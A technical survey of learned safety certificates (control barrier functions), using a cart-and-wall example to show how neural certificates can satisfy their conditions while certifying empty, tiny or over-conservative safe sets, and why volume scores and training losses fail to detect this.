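# Degenerate, vacuous and over-conservative solutions in learned safety certificates

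## Safety certificates, safety filters and the largest safe set

A safety certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of a controlled system, such as a robot or an aircraft. The number's sign marks the states from which some controller can keep the system out of danger forever. Engineers use certificates to prove before deployment that a controller will not cause a crash, and to correct a controller's commands while it runs. The second use suits controllers that nobody can analyze directly, including learned ones. Researchers have recently begun to train neural networks as certificates, because exact methods for computing them become impractical for systems with more than a few state variables.

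In a characteristic training failure, the network satisfies every condition in the definition of a certificate but marks no state as safe, or only states in which the machine stands still. The safety claim is then true but useless to anyone who needs the machine to do a job.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the mathematics behind safety certificates to the 1940s, when Mitio Nagumo gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a dynamical system never to leave a given set. Viability theory later extended the idea to systems with a control input. The control barrier function (CBF), the kind of certificate that most current work uses, builds on both. Sign conventions differ between papers. Here, the certificate B marks a state x as safe when B(x) ≤ 0, while many authors write h = −B and treat h ≥ 0 as safe.

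### States, limits and invariant sets

The state x is the list of numbers that, together with the future commands, determines how the system will move. For a cart on a straight track it consists of the position p and the velocity v. The control u is the quantity that the controller sets at each moment, here the cart's acceleration. Most of the theory assumes dynamics of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

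where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, f(x) is the motion that the system has when u is zero, and g(x) describes how strongly the control acts on each part of the state. Motors and brakes have limits, so u has to lie in some allowed set U. The designer also lists the states to avoid, which form the unsafe set.

The cart's dynamics are ṗ = v and v̇ = u, with |u| ≤ 1. A wall stands at p = 0, and the unsafe set is p < 0. This system is called the double integrator. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) uses the same cart, with the same limits, to show how certificates go wrong.

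A safe system must be able to stay out of the unsafe set in the future as well as now. A cart at p = 1 with v = −3 has not hit the wall, but it will, because even the hardest braking needs 4.5 units of track to stop it. Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard definition of a control-invariant set: for every state in the set, some control signal keeps the trajectory in the set at all later times. If such a set contains no unsafe state, a system that starts inside it can stay safe forever.

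### The largest safe set

The cart is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose that it moves toward the wall at speed |v|. Full braking, u = 1, removes one unit of speed per unit of time, so the cart stops after |v| units of time. Its average speed on the way is |v|/2, and it therefore covers v²/2. If p is smaller than that, no allowed control can save it, since weaker braking only lengthens the stop. If p is at least v²/2, the cart can brake and then stand still. A cart that is at rest or moving away from the wall needs only p ≥ 0. The largest safe set is therefore

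p ≥ 0 and, when v < 0, v² ≤ 2p.

The cart may approach at speeds up to 2 at p = 2 and up to 10 at p = 50. The curved part of the boundary is half a parabola, and on it the controller must brake fully. The quantity v² − 2p must stay at or below zero, and it changes at the rate 2v(u − 1). Because v is negative, that rate is zero under full braking and positive under anything weaker.

Every system has a largest safe set, which viability theorists call the viability kernel. It is the union of all control-invariant sets that contain no unsafe state. The union contains no unsafe state because none of those sets does. It is also control-invariant, because each state in it belongs to at least one of the sets, and some control signal keeps the trajectory inside that set and hence inside the union. The union includes every state that could be safe. If some control avoids the unsafe set forever from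 x, the states along that trajectory form a control-invariant set with no unsafe state, so the union includes x.

The smallest safe set is the empty set. It meets the definition, which places a condition on every state in the set, because it has no states.

### The two conditions on a control barrier function

In the form that So and colleagues use, a continuously differentiable function B is a CBF if it meets two conditions:

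- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B(x) ≤ 0, some allowed control u gives Ḃ ≤ −α(B(x)).

Ḃ is the rate at which B changes as the system moves, and α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, usually α(B) = cB for a positive constant c. The states with B ≤ 0 form the certified set. The first condition excludes unsafe states from this set, and the second, called the descent condition, prevents the system from leaving it.

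When α(B) = cB, the inequality Ḃ ≤ −cB implies B(t) ≤ B(0)e^(−ct), so if B starts negative, it can rise toward zero but never past it. At the boundary, α is zero and B may not rise, which is Nagumo's condition. α also limits how fast B may rise in the interior, allowing a faster rise further from the boundary.

On the cart, a suitable certificate is B = −p when v ≥ 0 and B = v²/2 − p when v < 0. Its certified set is exactly the largest safe set. When the cart is moving toward the wall, Ḃ = |v|(1 − u). Full braking makes this zero, so the descent condition holds for every choice of α. If a designer left α out and required Ḃ ≤ 0 everywhere, any cart with v < 0 would have to brake at full strength, however far it was from the wall. More generally, Ames and colleagues judge earlier barrier methods overly strong and conservative because they held the system inside every level set of the function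 rather than only the outermost one.

In the invariance theorem, Ames and colleagues require that the gradient of B not vanish on the boundary and that the controller be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output cannot jump between neighboring states. The cart shows why continuity matters. When it rests against the wall, with p = v = 0, Ḃ is zero whatever u is, so the inequality alone would allow u = −1, which would drive the cart into the wall. Continuity rules this out because u must be 1 all along the parabola that leads to this state.

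The same paper also proves a converse. If some control law keeps the system inside a compact set, and the set is described by a function whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, then that function is a CBF on the set. Requiring a certificate to be a CBF is therefore a minor restriction in principle, and the definition is rarely the reason a certified set is too small.

### The safety filter

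*Safety with Agency* (2025) defines a safety filter as a supervisory scheme that monitors a system continuously and adjusts its planned actions when it must, to prevent catastrophic failure. A CBF turns this into a small optimization. At each moment the nominal controller, which pursues the task and may know nothing about walls, proposes an action û. The filter then solves

minimize ‖u − û‖² over u in U, subject to ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −α(B(x)).

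The left side of the constraint is Ḃ, expanded with the chain rule. Because the control enters the dynamics linearly, the constraint is linear in u and the problem is a quadratic program, one of the easiest kinds of optimization to solve. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the scheme on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, with actuator bounds. If û already satisfies the constraint, the filter passes it on unchanged.

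For the cart with α(B) = cB and v < 0, the constraint reduces to a floor under the acceleration:

u ≥ 1 − c(p − v²/2)/|v|.

Suppose the nominal controller commands u = −1, full acceleration toward the wall, while the cart is approaching at speed 2, and set c = 1. At p = 10 the floor is −3, so the filter leaves the command unchanged. At p = 4 the floor is 0, so the filter makes the cart coast. At p = 2, on the parabola, the floor is 1 and the cart brakes as hard as it can. The choice of c matters between these extremes. At p = 4, c = 2 would let the full command through, while c = 0.5 would impose half braking. All three filters keep the cart inside the same certified set and differ only in how early they intervene.

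The program has a solution only where some allowed control satisfies the constraint, which is where the descent condition holds. If the certificate is invalid at the current state, the filter has no control to output. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, therefore lists a fallback for failed optimizations among the requirements for a working filter, along with fresh state estimates.

### Why input limits make certificates hard to find

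Without limits on u, finding a CBF would be fairly easy. A candidate, as So and colleagues use the term, is any function that is positive on the unsafe states. If the control influences B directly and U is unbounded, a candidate is already a CBF, since a large enough input always satisfies a linear inequality. With limits, the certificate must account in advance for how long the system needs to react.

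The obvious candidate for the cart, B = −p, fails because Ḃ = −v does not contain u, so at the wall the control acts too late to stop the cart. The higher-order CBF, a standard recipe for position constraints, includes the velocity by using B = −v − kp together with p ≥ 0. The cart may then approach no faster than k times its distance from the wall. But with k = 1, a cart at p = 4 may approach at speed 4, from which it needs 8 units to stop. Staying on the line v = −kp takes an acceleration of k²p, which exceeds the limit of 1 when p is greater than 1/k². Every positive k therefore fails on a long enough track, and So and colleagues conclude that only k = 0 is valid. They call that choice overly conservative because it forbids all movement toward the wall.

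The designer has to find an α as well as a set. Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* that when inputs are bounded, the choice of α can determine whether a candidate is valid. According to So and colleagues, many papers that propose CBFs leave out actuator limits.

### Computing the largest set, and learning a certificate instead

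The reference method for finding the largest safe set is Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability. It starts from a function that is positive exactly on the unsafe states. For the cart, this function can be −p. For each state x, the method computes V(x), the lowest peak of this function that the controller can achieve along the trajectory from x. The system can stay safe from exactly the states where V ≤ 0. For the cart, V is the function B of the worked example. Liu and Mallada describe the same computation as finding every state from which all controls lead into the unsafe set. The complement of those states is the largest safe control-invariant set.

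For most nonlinear systems, V has no formula, so a solver computes it at every node of a grid over the state space. The number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 101 grid points per coordinate, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) counts 10,201 nodes for two state variables and more than 10¹² for six, which requires several terabytes to store the values of V alone. So and colleagues put the practical limit at five dimensions in 2023, and it has hardly changed since. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives roughly five or six, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) gives six on standard hardware.

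Computing the largest safe set on a grid is already difficult with six state variables. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026), computing the value function for a vehicle of that size took over 115 hours, even on a coarsened grid. The controller built on it crashed before finishing a three-lap trial because interpolation between the coarse nodes was too imprecise. Beyond six dimensions, there is mostly no grid solution to compare against. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) had to drop every baseline that needed true grid values for a quadrotor with ten state variables. The F-16 model on which So and colleagues test their method has sixteen. On systems of that size, nobody can compare a learned certificate with the true largest set to see how much is missing.

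Sum-of-squares programming, the main alternative to grids, uses convex optimization to search for a polynomial certificate. It generally needs polynomial dynamics. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) adds that the designer must choose the polynomial terms carefully. Neural networks have neither restriction, which explains most of their appeal.

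To train a neural CBF, a researcher samples states and adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss that sums penalties for broken conditions. One penalty applies where B is not positive at an unsafe sample, another where the descent condition fails, and usually a third where B is positive at samples the researcher has labeled safe. Without the third penalty, the loss has useless minima. A low loss on the samples proves nothing about the states between them, so verification has to cover the whole state space. So and colleagues stress that without verification, no safety guarantee can be claimed. Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into small simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) and compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on B and its rate of change over each. If the bounds prove that the conditions hold, the simplex needs no further work. If they are too loose to tell,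 the program splits the simplex and tries again. If they show a violation, the region is a counterexample that the researcher can use in further training. The computation required varies enormously with the system. For networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, their quickest benchmark took 1.66 seconds and 1,432 regions, compared with 635 seconds for an older solver, and their slowest took about 36 minutes and three million regions.

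## How a valid certificate can be useless

A safety certificate is valid if it meets every condition in its definition, and invalid otherwise. Validity depends only on the dynamics, the input limits and the unsafe set. A certificate is useful to the extent that a machine can do its job without leaving the certified set, so usefulness also depends on the task and comes in degrees. For example, a cart that has to park half a unit from the wall needs certified states all the way to that point, while a cart that only drives away from the wall does not.

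The natural benchmark for a certificate's usefulness is the best performance that safety permits. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a perfect safety filter as one that changes an action only when it would take the system out of its largest safe set. They prove that a controller trained by trial and error behind such a filter, and then run behind the same filter, can match the long-run reward of the best safe controller. A filter based on a smaller set may lower the achievable reward, and Oh and colleagues warn that an overly restrictive one can keep the agent from performing its task. The performance lost by using a certificate is the gap between the best performance inside its certified set and the best performance inside the largest safe set.

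### The kinds of useless certificate

The constant function B(x) = 1 is a valid certificate for any system, but the set it certifies is empty. It is positive at every unsafe state, and the descent condition applies only where B ≤ 0, which is nowhere. The same problem can occur with a rigorous guarantee. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) learn a piecewise linear function W from sampled transitions. Their central theorem lists constraints that guarantee the set W ≤ 0 is control-invariant. A W that equals the same small positive number everywhere meets all of these constraints if the multipliers in them are set to 2, and its certified set is empty. The guarantee is sound but does not make the set large, so Strong and colleagues also maximize the set's volume in the same optimization.

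**The tiny set.** On the cart, B = (p − 1)² + v² − 0.01 certifies a disk of radius 0.1 around the state of rest at p = 1. The control u = 1 − p keeps the state at a constant distance from the center, so the disk is control-invariant, and it lies well clear of the wall. Every condition holds at real states, and the gradient does not vanish on the boundary. But a cart kept in this set can never move more than 0.1 from p = 1.

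The states with v = 0 and p ≥ 0, called the standstill set, form a control-invariant set because u = 0 keeps a resting cart at rest. The function B = v² + min(p, 0)² is zero on this set and positive everywhere else, so it meets both conditions on a CBF. But it fails as a filter because its gradient is zero on the whole set. The inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0 for every control, so a resting cart may set off toward the wall at full acceleration. Requiring a nonzero gradient on the boundary rules out this function and any other function for the same set. Where B is zero and its gradient is not, B is negative at some nearby points, so the certified set cannot be just a line. A narrow band around v = 0 still meets this requirement. In a later section, the controller itself brings the system to a stop, which makes the conditions easy to meet.

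Some systems have no standstill set. The running example in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* is a car on a race track whose speed must stay between 0.1 and 1.5 meters per second. A car that stops breaks this constraint, so a certificate with a non-empty set has to describe how the car can keep driving.

A control-invariant set can be large and still block the task. The states with v ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0 include half of all the velocities the cart can have. This set is control-invariant because any u ≥ 0 keeps a resting cart from moving toward the wall, and a cart with v ≥ 0 never gets closer to it. For the same reason, a cart that has reached p = 1.5 can never return to p = 1.4. This is the set that So and colleagues obtain from the higher-order recipe with k = 0, the only valid choice.

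Definitions differ in how many of these cases they exclude. *CPED-NCBFs* (2025), a paper on learning CBFs from expert demonstrations, assumes that the certified set has a non-empty interior, which excludes the empty set and the standstill line. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) requires the certified set to contain a non-empty set of initial states that the designer chooses in advance, which also excludes the empty set. Neither definition excludes the disk if the initial set is small enough to fit inside it, or v ≥ 0 if the cart starts out moving away from the wall, because neither specifies where the machine must be able to go from its starting states.

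### Comparing sets on the cart

The usual way to compare certified sets is by volume, which for the cart's two state variables means area. Vertovec and colleagues list two possible aims for a designer, maximizing the volume and covering a given set of initial states. They use the tanh activation function in all their networks because it consistently gave them the largest control-invariant sets.

Computing areas requires a finite box of states, here 0 ≤ p ≤ 2, |v| ≤ 2, which has area 8. The states in the box from which the cart can no longer stop have area 4/3, so the largest safe set has area 6.67. The table gives the area of several control-invariant sets within the box, and the shortest time a cart needs to travel from rest at p = 1.5 to rest at p = 0.5 while staying inside each set.

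| Certified set (all with p ≥ 0) | Area in the box | Share of the largest safe set | Time from p = 1.5 to p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe set | 6.67 | 100% | 2.0 |
| v ≥ −p/√2 | 5.41 | 81% | 2.2 |
| v ≥ 0 | 4 | 60% | impossible |
| Speed limit: \|v\| ≤ 0.5, within the largest safe set | 1.98 | 30% | 2.5 |
| Disk of radius 0.1 around rest at p = 1 | 0.03 | 0.5% | impossible |
| Standstill line, v = 0 | 0 | 0% | impossible |
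| Empty set | 0 | 0% | impossible |

The set v ≥ −p/√2 needs a change to stay control-invariant beyond the box. It comes from the higher-order recipe with k = 1/√2, and the cart can follow its boundary line only where p ≤ 2. For p > 2, the set has to continue as v ≥ −√2, a speed limit that the cart can respect by coasting. When the cart reaches p = 2 at this speed, it brakes fully and then eases off as it follows the line toward p = 0. With this extension, the set is control-invariant on a track of any length. The speed-limited set is also control-invariant, because the cart can coast at the limit and brake fully if it meets the parabola close to the wall.

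On the fastest trip, the cart accelerates toward the wall for one unit of time and brakes for one more, reaching a speed of 1 at p = 1. The set v ≥ −p/√2 allows a speed of only 0.71 there, so the cart has to follow the set's boundary for part of the way and arrives about 10% later. That delay is modest for a set that has lost a fifth of the volume. Under the speed limit, the cart arrives 25% later, although the set has lost 70% of the volume.

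The set v ≥ 0 has twice the area of the speed-limited set, yet a cart inside it cannot make the trip. The larger set can be less useful here because neither set contains the other. If one control-invariant set contains another, every trip possible in the smaller set is also possible in the larger one, so adding states can only help. But when two certificates are trained separately, each set usually includes states that the other lacks, so the one with the larger volume may not be more useful.

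### What volume misses

The 60% share for v ≥ 0 depends partly on the box. If the track is extended to 0 ≤ p ≤ 50 with the same velocities, the set covers 50% of the largest safe set's area. With 0 ≤ p ≤ 2 and speeds up to 10, it covers 88%, because nearly all the added states with v < 0 are unsafe and all those with v ≥ 0 are safe. In a box that contains only carts moving toward the wall, it covers 0%. The certificate is the same in all these cases. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without its box, and percentages from papers that use different boxes are not comparable.

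Volume also gives every state in the box the same weight, whether or not the machine ever visits it. All of the area in v ≥ 0 represents carts moving away from the wall. A cart that docks at the wall passes through none of those states on its way in, and the trip in the table touches the set v ≥ 0 only at its two endpoints, where the cart is at rest. One could weight states by how often a good controller visits them, but then the score depends on the controller, and a certificate that scores well for one task may score badly for another.

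The percentages are harder to interpret when there are more state variables. Suppose a certificate gives up 5% of the safe range in each coordinate, and the safe ranges form a box. It keeps 90% of the volume with two coordinates, but only 44% with sixteen, as in the F-16 model mentioned earlier. A figure of 44% would suggest a serious fault on the cart, but on the aircraft it can result from a fairly mild margin in each coordinate.

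On systems of that size, the largest safe set is also usually unknown, so the certified set can't be measured against it. Random sampling can still estimate the certified share of the box. But if 5% of the samples are certified, the other 95% may be states that no controller could save, or a better certificate might include most of them. The same problem arose when So and colleagues tested two quadcopters, which together have twelve state variables. They counted the sampled starting states from which the system failed, and noted that some samples may lie in the true unsafe region, where even an optimal filter would fail. A perfect score on that measure may therefore be out of reach, and nobody knows the best attainable score.

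A researcher can still prove that a certificate leaves out particular safe states. On the cart, v ≥ 0 omits the state p = 1, v = −1. A simulation from that state with full braking ends with the cart at rest at p = 0.5, which is safe, so the omitted state was safe too. The same test works in any dimension if the run ends in a state already known to be safe, and repeating it from other omitted states gives a lower bound on the number of safe states left out. If every controller tried from a state fails, the result is less informative, because a better controller might exist.

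Volume is a weak guide to usefulness, so it helps to measure task performance directly. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* places each certificate in a filter in front of the same nominal controller and records both task progress and safety. Its car has only five state variables, so the largest safe set can also be computed on a grid for comparison. Even a complete description of the set would not show how early the filter intervenes inside it, so later measurements count refused actions as well as safe states missing from the set.

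### Invalid certificates and systems with little to certify

An over-conservative certificate leaves out safe states, which reduces performance. An invalid one may include states from which a crash is unavoidable. Scoring certificates by volume alone favors the second error. The candidate B = −p certifies the whole box, 120% of the area of the largest safe set, including a cart at p = 1 that is approaching at speed 2 and needs two units to stop. So and colleagues trace both errors to the choice of states labeled safe for training. If the labels cover too much, no valid CBF can satisfy every term of the loss, and the network learns a certified set that is too large and breaks the descent condition. If they cover too little, a valid certificate exists but can be overly conservative. Any size score should therefore be reported with a separate count of unsafe states that the certificate marks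 as safe.

Even a count of zero does not establish validity. The set v ≥ −p, which the higher-order recipe gives for k = 1, has 90% of the largest safe set's area in the box, compared with 81% for v ≥ −p/√2. The cart can stop in time from every state in it, yet the set is not control-invariant. At p = 1.5 and v = −1.5, staying inside requires an acceleration of 1.5, but the cart's maximum is 1. Full braking takes the cart out of the set, although it comes to rest safely at p = 0.375. A filter based on this certificate would have to use its fallback there. Comparing the set with ground truth would miss this fault, which only a check of the descent condition can find.

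A certified set can also be restrictive because of the machine's limits, and it is then a mistake to fault the certificate. Suppose the cart has no engine or brakes, so that u is always zero and its velocity never changes. The largest safe set is then exactly v ≥ 0, because any cart that moves toward the wall will hit it. If there is a second wall at p = 2, the largest safe set is the standstill line. Both sets are useless for the original cart, but they are the best possible for a cart that cannot change its velocity.

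Weak brakes have a similar effect. With two walls and a limit of |u| ≤ 0.01, the largest safe set takes up under 7% of the box. A certificate that covered this whole set would look tiny but omit no safe states. A small or oddly shaped set is therefore a reason to investigate, but only an omitted safe state is evidence of a fault. Even then, the designer must have been able to know that the state was safe. If nobody has measured the brakes precisely, there is a good reason to leave a margin.

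### Vacuous truth in formal verification

Engineers who verify computer hardware encountered the logical problem behind empty certificates long ago. In model checking, a program explores all the behaviors of a design and reports whether a formula holds in all of them. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, use the specification "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A design that never sends a request satisfies this formula vacuously, and an engineer who reads "verified" may not notice that the request line is broken. Beer and colleagues had described a method that detects such cases automatically for a limited class of formulas, and Kupferman and Vardi extended it to CTL\*, a much broader temporal logic. These methods also produce an "interesting witness", a behavior that satisfies the formula and contains a request.

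Like the request formula, the descent condition is an if-then statement. If B(x) ≤ 0, then some allowed control must keep the rate at which B changes at or below −α(B). Vertovec and colleagues have their verifier check that, at every state outside the unsafe set, either the certificate does not mark the state as safe or the descent inequality holds. At unsafe states, the certificate must not mark the state as safe. The constant B = 1 marks no state as safe, so it passes everywhere. The "Certified (%)" column in their results shows 100.0 for all six benchmarks. This is the share of the state space on which the verifier proved the formula, so a certificate with an empty safe set would also score 100.0.

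For a certificate, the simplest witness is a single state with B ≤ 0, and random sampling will find one quickly unless the set is very small. This check catches only the empty set in the table. The disk, the standstill line and v ≥ 0 all contain states where the descent condition applies and holds, so they are not vacuous in the model checker's sense. Exposing v ≥ 0 requires a richer witness, such as a trajectory that stays in the certified set and takes the cart from p = 1.5 to p = 0.5. No such trajectory exists. The designer has to specify which trips matter, because the certificate's definition does not.

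Vacuity is not always a fault. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous result as a problem, so a user might wait a long time for a warning that does not matter. Similarly, a state that a certificate omits is harmless if the machine never needs to go there, and a list of all omitted states would make it hard to find the few that block the task.

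Useless certificates are also a case of specification gaming, in which an optimizer meets the written objective but misses its purpose. An "if … then" condition is true when its second part holds or its first part fails. The designer wants training to find a function for which a safe control exists at every certified state, but raising B until the troublesome states are no longer certified lowers the penalty just as well. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes the same problem in reactive synthesis, where a program constructs a system from a specification of the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system provides these guarantees". The constructed system can satisfy this specification by forcing the environment to break the assumptions. The paper therefore adds goals to the specification, including that the system should, where possible, help the environment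 to meet its assumptions. In both cases the proof is correct, but the written conditions omit something the designer took for granted, so the optimizer can miss the purpose without any intention to deceive.

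## Why the training loss accepts an empty or tiny safe set

A useless certificate can come out of training only if it scores well on the penalties in the loss. So and colleagues write out the basic loss, without labeled safe states, which has two parts:

- At each unsafe sample x, the unsafe penalty is [ε − B(x)]₊.
- At every sample x, safe or unsafe, the descent penalty is [∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)π(x)) + cB(x)]₊.

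Here [z]₊ equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The small positive margin ε is used to enforce the strict inequality B > 0. The controller π supplies the control at each state, and c is the constant in α(B) = cB. Because ∇B·(f + gπ) is the rate Ḃ under that controller, the descent penalty is zero exactly when Ḃ ≤ −cB. Training minimizes the sum over all samples, and a loss of zero at every state would prove both CBF conditions.

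Neither penalty requires B ≤ 0 at any state. The unsafe penalty falls as B rises and reaches zero at B = ε. The descent penalty compares how fast B changes with how large it is. Their sum does not depend on how many states the network certifies. The minimizer may have a small or even empty invariant set, as So and colleagues note. How easily this happens depends on where the designer applies the descent penalty. Some methods apply it only to certified states, some only to the boundary of the certified set, and some, like the loss above, to all states.

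### Descent only at certified states

If the loss follows the CBF definition literally and penalizes violations of the descent condition only where B ≤ 0, any function that is at least ε everywhere has zero loss, both on the samples and between them. The gradient is also zero, so if a randomly initialized network's output happens to exceed ε at every sample, training leaves the network unchanged, with an empty certified set.

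### Descent only on the boundary

Nagumo's condition concerns only the boundary of the set, where B = 0, and checking only the boundary saves computation. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used networks with ReLU activations, which make B linear on each of many small pieces of the state space. Its verifier tested descent only on the pieces that the boundary crosses. An empty set has no boundary, so there is nothing to test, and the guarantee covers no starting state.

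Their training loss would also have accepted a constant function if it had left out the penalty on samples from a given initial set, where B has to be at most −ε. At each sample, the descent term is computed by finding a control close to the nominal one that keeps the state from moving toward the outside of the set. The term penalizes any deviation from the nominal control and any relaxation of the constraint. If B is constant, its gradient is zero, so the nominal control needs no change and the descent term is zero. A constant of ε or more also satisfies the condition on the unsafe samples. Another term rewards similar patterns of active neurons along the boundary, but such a constant has no boundary along which to compare them. For B = ε, the initial-set penalty is 2ε per sample before weighting, which is small if ε is small. The conditions that the verifier proves do not involve the initial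 set.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) is an example of the boundary version. It encloses the set where B = 0, bounds the rate of change of B there, and stops training once the total loss is zero. Its algorithm takes an initial set as input. Without one, a network that never crosses zero would meet the stopping rule.

A tiny set also has an advantage here because it has less boundary where a violation can occur. In the cart example, the boundary of the disk of radius 0.1 has length 0.63. The curved and vertical edges of the largest safe set, within the box 0 ≤ p ≤ 2, |v| ≤ 2, have a total length of 4.96.

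### Descent everywhere

Applying the descent penalty at every sample rules out the constant function, at least if training continues until the loss is exactly zero. A constant B = ε never decreases, so it incurs a penalty of cε at each sample. However, So and colleagues argue that the penalty does not rule out a different kind of function.

So and colleagues start from a control-Lyapunov function B̂, which engineers use to prove that a controller can steer a system to a target state. B̂ is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and at every state some allowed control makes it shrink at a rate of at least ĉB̂. They state that if ĉ is larger than the c in the loss, B̂ + d has zero loss for every sufficiently small constant d > 0. Since B̂ + d is positive everywhere, its certified set is empty.

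Substituting B̂ + d into the descent penalty shows where this holds. With the control that shrinks B̂, the expression inside the hinge is at most

−(ĉ − c)B̂ + cd.

This expression is zero or negative wherever B̂ ≥ cd/(ĉ − c), so the loss adds no penalty far from the target. At the target, B̂ reaches its minimum of zero, so its gradient vanishes and the expression equals cd whatever the control. Because cd is positive, the shifted function cannot reach exactly zero loss over the whole state space. The unshifted function, with d = 0, does reach it, but it certifies only one point.

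The claim by So and colleagues still holds if the loss is a sum over finitely many samples, as it is in practice. A small enough d leaves every sample outside the penalized region, unless one of them is exactly the target.

The correction also applies to functions other than Lyapunov functions. If any differentiable B reaches its lowest value in the interior of the region where the loss applies, its gradient is zero there and the expression equals c times that lowest value. Zero loss then forces the lowest value to be zero or negative, so at least one state is certified. *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees* (Chen, Molu and Fazlyab, 2024) derives a related result in discrete time. It shows that if the value of B at the next step is at most γB(x) at every state in a bounded workspace, with γ between 0 and 1, then the limit of B along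 any trajectory that stays in the workspace is at most zero. A continuous function that is positive throughout a closed, bounded workspace therefore cannot meet this condition if even one trajectory stays there.

### Why sampling misses the violation

A simple system shows how small the penalized region can be. Under ẋ = −x, every coordinate of the state decays toward zero. The samples come from the cube where each coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and a state is unsafe if its first coordinate is at least 0.9. Because of the decay, all other states stay safe forever, so the largest safe set fills 95% of the cube.

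Take B = |x|² + d with c = 1 and d = 0.01. B is at least 0.82 at every unsafe state, so the unsafe penalty is zero for any ordinary margin. Its rate of change is −2|x|², and the expression inside the descent penalty is

−2|x|² + |x|² + d = 0.01 − |x|².

It is positive only where |x| < 0.1. The table gives this ball's share of the cube's volume and the average number of uniform random samples needed to land one in the ball.

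| State variables | Share of the cube with a penalty | Samples needed for one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.0079 | 127 |
| 3 | 0.00052 | 1,900 |
| 6 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 12 million |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 trillion |

With one state variable, random sampling would reveal the problem at once. With ten, a program drawing a million samples per second would take about 46 days on average to find one that incurs a penalty. Until then the measured loss is exactly zero, although the function certifies 0% of the cube when it should certify 95%. Even then, the training signal would be weak, because the penalty is at most 0.01.

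Formal verification can still accept an empty or tiny safe set if it checks only the CBF definition. The formula that Vertovec and colleagues verify holds throughout the cube, as it also does for the constant B = 1.

A designer who knows the target could add it to the samples. The penalty there is cd, so gradient descent would reduce d to zero and then stop, and the certified set would have grown from nothing to a single point. Beyond that, the loss is flat. The function |x|² − r² certifies a ball of radius r, and its descent expression, −|x|² − r², is negative everywhere. With ε = 0.01, balls of radius 0.001 and 0.89 both have zero loss.

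### A flat loss on the cart

On the cart, even the version that applies descent everywhere can have exactly zero loss with an empty set. Let the controller π in the loss always accelerate away from the wall, u = 1, and write B\* for the exact certificate found earlier, which is −p when v ≥ 0 and v²/2 − p when v < 0. B\* never rises under this controller. For any constant s ≥ 0, define

B = e^(−cv)(B\* + s).

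As v grows at rate 1, the factor e^(−cv) shrinks at relative rate c. So Ḃ ≤ −cB at every state, and the descent penalty is zero for every s. The factor is always positive, so only the sign of B\* + s determines which states are certified. With s = 0 the certified set is the largest safe set, and raising s moves its boundary away from the wall. The table uses c = 1, ε = 0.01 and the same box as before, with unsafe samples at p < 0 and |v| ≤ 2.

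| s | Share of the largest safe set certified | Descent penalty | Unsafe penalty per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | up to 0.01 |
| 0.08 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 44% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Only the best certificate in the table, the one with the largest safe set, can have a positive loss. Its value is close to zero at unsafe states just behind the wall, where the loss requires at least 0.01. The empty set can therefore have a lower loss than the largest safe set.

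This is consistent with the argument about the lowest value of B, because under constant acceleration the cart never comes to rest and leaves every bounded box. When s is large, B therefore keeps falling toward zero without reaching a minimum. If π brought the cart to rest inside the box, Ḃ would be zero at the resting state, and the loss could again be zero only if that state were certified. The controller used in training therefore affects which useless certificates are possible.

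Weighted averages of the functions for s = 0 and s = 2.1 give the functions in between in the table. Chen and colleagues pointed out that, for a fixed controller, any weighted average of two valid barrier functions is also valid. They used this convexity to guarantee that their fine-tuning would find a valid function if one existed within the class being searched. On the cart, the same property means that the loss does not increase as the weights shift from a nearly perfect certificate to an empty one.

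Some methods stop training as soon as the loss reaches zero. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) trains a certificate and a controller jointly and treats zero total loss as proof of safety. It suggests replacing the hinge with smoother penalties during training and using the original loss only to decide when to stop. If two certificates both have zero loss, this stopping rule does not favor the one with the larger safe set. Which one training produces depends on the starting weights and the path of training. To influence the size of the safe set, the designer has to add something to the loss, such as labeled safe states or a volume term.

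### How training can drift toward small sets

Counterexample-guided training is one way that training might reach these useless minima, though their existence does not show that it does. A verifier searches for states that break a condition and adds them to the training data. As Vertovec and colleagues define it, a counterexample to the descent condition must be a certified state. Retraining can remove it by reshaping B until some allowed control keeps the system inside the set, but this may be impossible with the available brakes. It is simpler to raise B above zero at that state, so that the state is no longer certified. This works for any system and requires no information about the dynamics.

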